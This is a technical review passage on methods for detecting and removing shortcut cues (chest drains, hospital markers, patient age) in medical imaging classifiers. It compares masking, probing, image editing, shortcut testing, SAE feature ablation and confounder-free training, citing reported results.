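Some shortcuts can't be added to a baseline because nobody recorded them. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) gives chest drains on X-rays and pen marks on photographs of moles as examples of shortcuts, and finding such cues takes other methods. Those methods establish three different facts, which are easy to confuse:

- The data contain a shortcut, meaning that a cue other than the disease predicts the label.
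- The model encodes the cue, so a probe can recover it from the activations.
- The model's prediction depends on the cue, so changing the cue changes the output.

Suppose a model that detects collapsed lungs has one activation for air around the lung, one for a drain and one for the type of scanner, and computes its score as air + 2 × drain + 0 × scanner. If sick patients more often have drains and more often go to scanner A, the drain and the scanner are both shortcuts in the data. The model encodes both, but its score uses only the drain shortcut. A probe would identify the scanner perfectly, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

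| Method | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| Train on images with the diseased area removed | The data contain a shortcut |
| Predict the label from hospital, scanner or age alone | The data contain that shortcut |
| Probe the activations for hospital, scanner or age | The model encodes it |
| Edit the image, remove a feature or vary the encoding | The prediction depends on it |

### Removing the disease from the image

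If a network can recognise melanoma in photographs with the mole blacked out, something other than the mole must predict the label. Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, tried this on two collections of 872 and 2,594 skin images. They trained and tested the same type of network on four versions of each image:

1. the original
2. the lesion in black, with its outline still visible
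3. a black rectangle over the lesion, which hides its border
4. a black square of at least 250 × 250 pixels, which covers about 70% of the image and hides the size of most lesions

Even after all information about the lesion was removed, the network had a higher AUC than the benchmark of 0.67 set by 157 dermatologists looking at complete images. The comparison is uneven because the dermatologists judged a different set of images. One of the two collections is teaching material with unusually clear cases, and a simple checklist of visible signs has an AUC of 0.917 on it. The result is better read as showing that healthy skin and photographic artefacts predict the diagnosis in these collections.

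A mask can also leak information about the lesion. A tight rectangle reveals the lesion's size, and lesions too big for the 250-pixel square kept a bigger rectangle. Since melanomas tend to be larger than harmless moles, part of the network's score could come from a real sign of disease. In *Improving Lesion Detection by exploring bias on Skin Lesion dataset*, Trivedi, Muppalla and colleagues (2020) questioned the rectangles because they considered a lesion's shape important for diagnosis, and they used masks that preserve it. But these masks leave a real sign of cancer in the image, so a good score with them is weaker evidence of a shortcut.

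In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test on 93,203 chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital. They blacked out either the exact shape of the lungs or a rectangle around them, and trained a separate network on each version. Every network had an AUC of at least 0.85 for effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. The lowest AUC was 0.74, for pneumonia with the whole rectangle removed. A logistic regression on birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam had AUCs of only 0.72 for effusion and 0.60 for pneumonia, so the masked images must contain other cues.

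Some of those cues may be legitimate. The heart is still visible when only the lungs are missing, and fluid can show at the edge of the mask. To check, Sourget and colleagues gave a radiology resident a sample of the images. He found only 2 of the 35 cases in X-rays without lungs, and one of those was an enlarged heart. A radiologist would therefore not normally recognise most of what the networks used, although the resident had far less practice with masked images than the networks did.

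A network trained on masked images has to use whatever remains, so its score doesn't show what a network trained on complete images would use. Sourget and colleagues therefore also tested networks trained on complete X-rays. For all five conditions, these networks did better on X-rays with the lungs removed than on X-rays showing only the lungs. This suggests that they depend on areas outside the lungs, but lungs on a black background look like nothing in the training data, and a network may do badly on them for that reason alone.

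The networks trained on X-rays without the lungs had AUCs of 0.51 to 0.63 on complete X-rays from another hospital. This is consistent with the networks using shortcuts that exist only at the first hospital. But they had not been trained on any complete X-rays, which could also explain the drop.

For eye photographs, the same test may have missed a shortcut. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. The AUC was 0.58 or 0.44 with the disc hidden, depending on the shape of the mask, and 0.78 with only the disc visible. But when the team slightly enlarged the visible area in only the glaucoma images, the AUC of the disc-only network rose to 1.0. The network may be judging the size of the disc, which is not by itself a sign of glaucoma. Hiding the disc could not expose such a shortcut, because the shortcut is part of the disc. The larger opening also reveals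 a ring of tissue around the disc, which may have contributed to the increase.

### Reading the hospital from an X-ray

The best-known work on hospital cues is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). They combined X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, with X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. Ranking patients only by their hospital gave an AUC of 0.861, because about 92% of the pneumonia cases in the test set came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20% of the other X-rays.

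Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. The metal markers that technicians place on patients to distinguish left from right were a strong cue, but the network didn't need them. When the team divided each NIH X-ray into 49 regions, about 36 of them were each enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

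Another network classified portable X-rays from Mount Sinai as coming from the inpatient wards or the emergency department, and got all 6,254 test images right. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with inverted colours and distinctive text. The researchers noticed this only when they later looked through the images.

A network can recognize the department perfectly and still gain almost nothing from that cue alone when predicting pneumonia in this group. Pneumonia was present in 41.1% of the ward X-rays and 32.8% of the emergency ones, and most portable X-rays came from the wards. Based on these numbers, a classifier that used only the department would have an AUC of about 0.51.

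These two networks learned to recognise hospitals and departments, so their scores show that the X-rays contain this information. Testing whether a diagnostic model encodes it requires a probe on that model's frozen activations. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) did this for age, using a linear probe on a network trained to detect effusion. The probe's average error was 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 years for guessing the average age and 6.4 years for a network trained specifically to predict age. The effusion network therefore encodes some information about age, though much less than the X-ray contains.

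More recent foundation models also encode such attributes, but the strength of the evidence depends on the detector. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo et al., 2026) applied 13 detection methods to embeddings of chest X-rays from up to seven models. On one dataset, six to eight methods detected the patient's sex, and six or seven detected age and race. But three of the 13 methods also gave a false positive every time on artificial data with no such signal. Without those three, the counts fall to three to five out of ten for sex, and three or four for age and race.

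On a second dataset, only two or three of the ten remaining methods detected sex, and two detected age and race. The wide disagreement between methods for the same task matters more than the exact counts. Cajas and colleagues define a shortcut signal as information about the attribute that remains in the embedding among patients with the same diagnosis. By the distinction used here, that is encoding, and it doesn't show that any diagnosis depends on the attribute.

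Brown and colleagues show that networks can encode age about equally well but differ widely in how much their error rates vary with it. They compared networks with probe errors between 8.5 and 9.5 years, so a probe would not have distinguished them. When people with and without effusion had similar ages in the training data, the networks' error rates changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of life. When the people with effusion were about 11 years older, the change was 47% per decade.

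### Changing how common the disease is

Zech and colleagues tested dependence by changing only the link between hospital and disease. They built five datasets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%. The column for the hospital alone in this table follows from the rates, and the other two contain the AUCs of their networks:

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | Hospital alone | Network, same two hospitals | Network, Indiana |
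|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly a patient's hospital predicted pneumonia, the higher the networks scored at those two hospitals. None of the gain carried over to patients from Indiana, where scores fell, so the networks hadn't become better at recognising pneumonia. The fall in Indiana is less certain than the rise at the other two hospitals because only 39 Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia.

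A simpler check, which needs no new training, is to compare a model's AUC on pooled test patients with its AUC within each hospital. A network trained on all the original data from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled patients, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. Patients within one hospital can't be ranked by which hospital they came from, so much of the pooled score came from telling the hospitals apart.

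The same logic complicates tests of whether a model uses chest drains as a shortcut for detecting collapsed lungs. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) describes linear probes trained to detect collapsed lungs from the activations of MedCLIP, a model pretrained on X-rays and medical reports. The probes' AUC was 0.840 for X-rays with a drain and 0.812 for those without. The paper cites an earlier network with a much larger gap on the same dataset, 0.940 against 0.770.

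The small gap doesn't rule out a shortcut. A classifier that recognised only drains would give everyone within each group the same score, so its AUC would be 0.5 both with and without drains, and there would be no gap. To reveal the shortcut, researchers would have to compare sick patients with drains and sick patients without drains separately to the same group of healthy patients.

The drain labels are also unreliable. For X-rays without a collapsed lung, another network produced the labels. Pedersen and colleagues inspected five of these X-rays, and three had a drain but were labelled as having none. The network also labelled 46% of the X-rays without a collapsed lung as having a drain, which seems high.

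Pedersen and colleagues also tracked the probes' confidence across the model's layers. For sick patients, it rose sharply in the later layers, which they consider typical of a shortcut located in one part of the image. But it rose whether or not the patients had drains, and a model could just as well detect the disease itself in its later layers.

### Editing the image

Editing the images is a more direct test, because it shows the same patient with and without the cue. In skin photographs, dark frames are more common around malignant lesions and ruler marks beside harmless ones. *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (2023) reports the effect of inserting frames or ruler marks into every test image. The F1 score changed by 12.7% for the least affected network and by 56.6% for the most affected one. After training with such artefacts inserted, the effect of frames on these two networks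 shrank by factors of 2.7 and 57.

A disease added to an X-ray is harder to check by eye than an inserted frame, and the result depends on the quality of the image generator. *RoentMod* (2025) used a generative model to add single findings to X-rays of healthy people. The edits also changed the predictions for other findings in every diagnostic model tested. For example, adding fluid in the lungs changed the prediction for a hernia.

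Such a change is a clear sign that the prediction depends on something other than a hernia. This dependence isn't always an error, because some diseases occur together, and a doctor who sees one may rightly suspect another. The generator may also alter parts of the image it was supposed to leave alone. A useful control would be an equally large edit that adds no disease.

### Varying how strongly a model encodes age

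Some attributes are hard to edit. Nobody can make a lung look 20 years older without changing features that also matter for diagnosis. Brown and colleagues therefore change the model instead of the image, in a procedure they call shortcut testing:

1. Train a network with shared layers and two outputs, one for the disease and one for the patient's age.
2. Multiply the training signal from the age output by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes the shared layers encode age more strongly, and a negative one makes them encode it less.
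3. Repeat this with 25 factors and five random starts each, which gives 125 networks.
4. For each network, measure how well a probe predicts age and how much the error rates change with age.
5. Check whether networks that encode age more strongly also have more unequal error rates.

If the prediction doesn't depend on the encoded age, step 5 should show no relationship. These are the rank correlations, with the signs arranged so that a positive value means stronger encoding goes with more unequal errors:

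| Diagnosis and attribute | Correlation | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion and age, original data | 0.224 | 0.016 |
| Effusion and age, larger age difference | 0.668 | < 0.001 |
| Effusion and age, balanced ages | −0.116 | 0.22 |
| Enlarged heart and race | 0.469 | < 0.001 |
| Acne and age | 0.177 | 0.075 |

The three effusion results are consistent with a working test. The correlation is strongest where the researchers had strengthened the link between age and disease, and is no longer significant where they had removed that link. In the original data, people with effusion were only three years older on average, so even a small difference can produce a detectable shortcut.

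The acne result is harder to interpret. People with acne were 18.6 years younger than the other patients, the network encoded age strongly, and its accuracy differed greatly by age. Brown and colleagues conclude that shortcut learning is not the main cause of this difference and suggest others, such as acne looking different in older people. But the correlation is only slightly smaller than the one for effusion in the original data and is just short of statistical significance, so a weak shortcut remains possible.

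Shortcut testing also requires researchers to know every patient's age or race and to have enough patients in each group to measure error rates. It detects whether a shortcut exists but doesn't measure how much harm the shortcut does.

### Removing features by name

All the tests so far start with a suspected shortcut, such as the hospital or a drain. With named features, someone can instead read what the model responds to and decide what shouldn't matter. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) reports the biographies experiment mentioned earlier, in which a classifier guessed professions partly from gender.

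The training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly. No analysis of those labels could reveal which of the two the classifier should use. The team trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and then proceeded as follows:

1. They used SAEs to rewrite the activations at many points in the model as features.
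2. For each feature, they estimated how much the classifier's loss would change if that feature were set to zero. This selected 67 features.
3. They looked at the texts that most strongly activate each feature and judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to a person's profession.
4. They set those 55 to zero and, in one version, retrained the classifier on the original data.

The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Gender accuracy in the table is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so the ideal is 50%. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

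| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Based on named concepts | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 SAE features removed, chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 SAE features removed by human judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
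| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Selecting features by human judgement worked as well for classifying professions as selecting them with the test set's gender labels, and better for the worst group. After retraining, the classifier nearly matched one trained on balanced data. The researchers couldn't interpret neurons, the individual units of the network, well enough to judge them, and selecting neurons with gender labels also worked poorly.

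This is good evidence that the original classifier depended on gender and that the feature names were accurate enough to act on. However, Marks and colleagues had built the training data around gender, so they knew what to look for. They removed 55 of the 67 selected features, and the main results don't include a control that removes 55 of them at random. The model was tiny and the task had only two professions. Deleting gendered words from the texts later worked well too, so the experiment doesn't show that SAE features are necessary when the shortcut is this easy to recognise.

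Many shortcuts in medicine can't be removed with a word list, and two recent projects apply the idea there. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) recreates the nurses and professors problem with chest X-rays, using training data in which every patient with a collapsed lung has a drain. An AI model receives X-rays with highlights on the patches that most strongly activate an SAE feature. It then scores the feature from 0 (real evidence of a collapsed lung) to 10 (a cue such as a drain, a wire or the edge of the image).

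The judge's medical knowledge substitutes for the missing data on patients without drains. But the judge sees only the strongest activations, and Shen's naming test showed that a name can fit those and still be wrong for weaker ones. For example, a feature that looks like "lung edge" in the highlighted patches may also respond weakly to drains.

*EXPOSE* (2026) identifies SAE features specific to one domain (a particular source of images) in pathology foundation models, which analyse images of tissue. It masks these features while training a linear classifier to predict relapse. The training images come from a single domain and the test images from others. Masking any features simplifies a classifier, which may help it transfer, so a fair test also needs the kind of random control described earlier.

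### Training a model to ignore a confounder

Once researchers know the confounder, they can also try to keep it out of the activations. In *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications* (Zhao, Adeli and Pohl, 2020), one task was to recognise HIV infection from brain scans of 122 patients and 223 healthy people. The patients were 51 years old on average and the healthy people 45, so an ordinary network could use signs of ageing as a shortcut.

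Their network has a feature extractor, a predictor for HIV and a predictor for age. Training adjusts the extractor to reduce

loss for HIV + *λ* × corr²(age, predicted age)

while the age predictor tries to make the correlation as large as possible. The extractor therefore has to find features that reveal HIV but give the age predictor nothing to work with. The second term uses only the healthy people. HIV speeds up the ageing of the brain, so removing everything related to age from the patients' scans would also remove signs of the infection.

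On a subset with matched ages, the new network had a balanced accuracy of 74.2%, compared with 68.4% for an ordinary network. The difference was largest among younger patients, where the new network found 62.7% of those with HIV and the ordinary one found 36.3%. When the team trained a fresh age predictor on each network's features, the correlation between real and predicted age was 0.95 for the ordinary network and 0.12 for the new one.

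A second task shows how easily the method can backfire. The network had to tell boys from girls by their brain scans, and the confounder was puberty, which girls reach earlier. The researchers had to choose whose scans to use for the puberty term. These are the balanced accuracies:

| Scans used to remove puberty | Everyone | Matched for puberty | Early puberty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary network) | 90.3% | 87.3% | 79.5% |
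| Boys | 88.8% | 88.5% | 87.8% |
| Girls | 85.2% | 84.3% | 78.2% |
| Both | 83.0% | 83.3% | 74.1% |

In the matched group, only the version that used boys improved on the ordinary network, and the version that used both sexes did worse than that network. Zhao and colleagues explain that the boys covered the full range of puberty scores, while few girls had low scores. Their explanation suggests a rule for choosing the group in advance, but they give it after comparing the results.

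Researchers must identify the confounder before using the method, and the experiments handled one confounder at a time. If all the patients are older than all the healthy people, no method can reliably separate disease from age using the data alone. If a probe fails to detect a confounder, that doesn't prove the confounder has been removed. Cajas and colleagues point to earlier work in which embeddings still clustered by a protected attribute after researchers had removed the apparent bias.

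Changing the data can be simpler. When Brown and colleagues balanced the ages of people with and without effusion, the networks became fairer, and the AUC was 0.883, compared with 0.882 on the original data. Making the network encode age less strongly only halved the inequality in the dataset with the larger age difference, and slightly reduced performance. Balancing requires enough patients of every age in both groups. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (Jabbour, 2020) reports another option for heart failure. Training on data skewed toward older patients had led to an AUC of 0.66, and a form of transfer learning, which starts from a network trained on another task, raised it to 0.84.

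### Shortcuts that survive the tests

A feature can have a clear name and still be a shortcut. "Chest drain" is one of the easiest features to understand on an X-ray, but a classifier that uses ten equally clear features could still fail on every untreated patient. The name helps only if someone asks whether the feature belongs in the diagnosis, as Holland and colleagues did when they excluded a pacemaker feature from their comparison with published markers.

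Diffuse shortcuts are harder to detect because people may never be able to say what they are. Sourget and colleagues used heatmaps to show which parts of an X-ray made a model more likely to predict an enlarged heart. Some heatmaps highlighted a pacemaker, which is easy to recognise. When the lungs were removed from the images, others highlighted areas at the edge, far from the heart, for no apparent reason. A scanner's noise pattern covers the whole image and might not show up on a heatmap.

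SAE features can also miss shortcuts. The SAEs in the biography experiment missed 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, and a shortcut in that remainder can't appear in any list of features. Tests that use hospital or scanner labels are more reliable for shortcuts nobody has named, because they work even if nobody understands the cue.

As the ascites example showed, an external cohort can't reveal a confounder that works the same way everywhere. Zech and colleagues warn that chest drains may be such a confounder. Suppose that at every hospital, 80% of X-rays with a collapsed lung show a drain, compared with 5% of the others. A classifier that detects only drains will have an AUC of 0.875 at every hospital, and external validation will seem to succeed. Its AUC will be 0.5 in an emergency department, where nobody has a drain yet. The test patients therefore have to be at the same stage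 of care as the patients the classifier is for, and adding more hospitals doesn't help if they all contribute treated patients.

No detection method can settle whether a model should use age, because age is a cause of many diseases as well as a confounder. A model that gives older people a higher risk of effusion may be right, and removing age can make it less accurate. Brown and colleagues therefore count the use of age as a shortcut only if it makes error rates more unequal without considerably improving performance, and they let the user decide what counts as considerable. By this standard, an ordinary network that missed almost two thirds of the younger patients in the HIV scans would be using a shortcut. For a disease that is truly rare in the young, a hospital might accept a higher miss rate among them in exchange for fewer false alarms.
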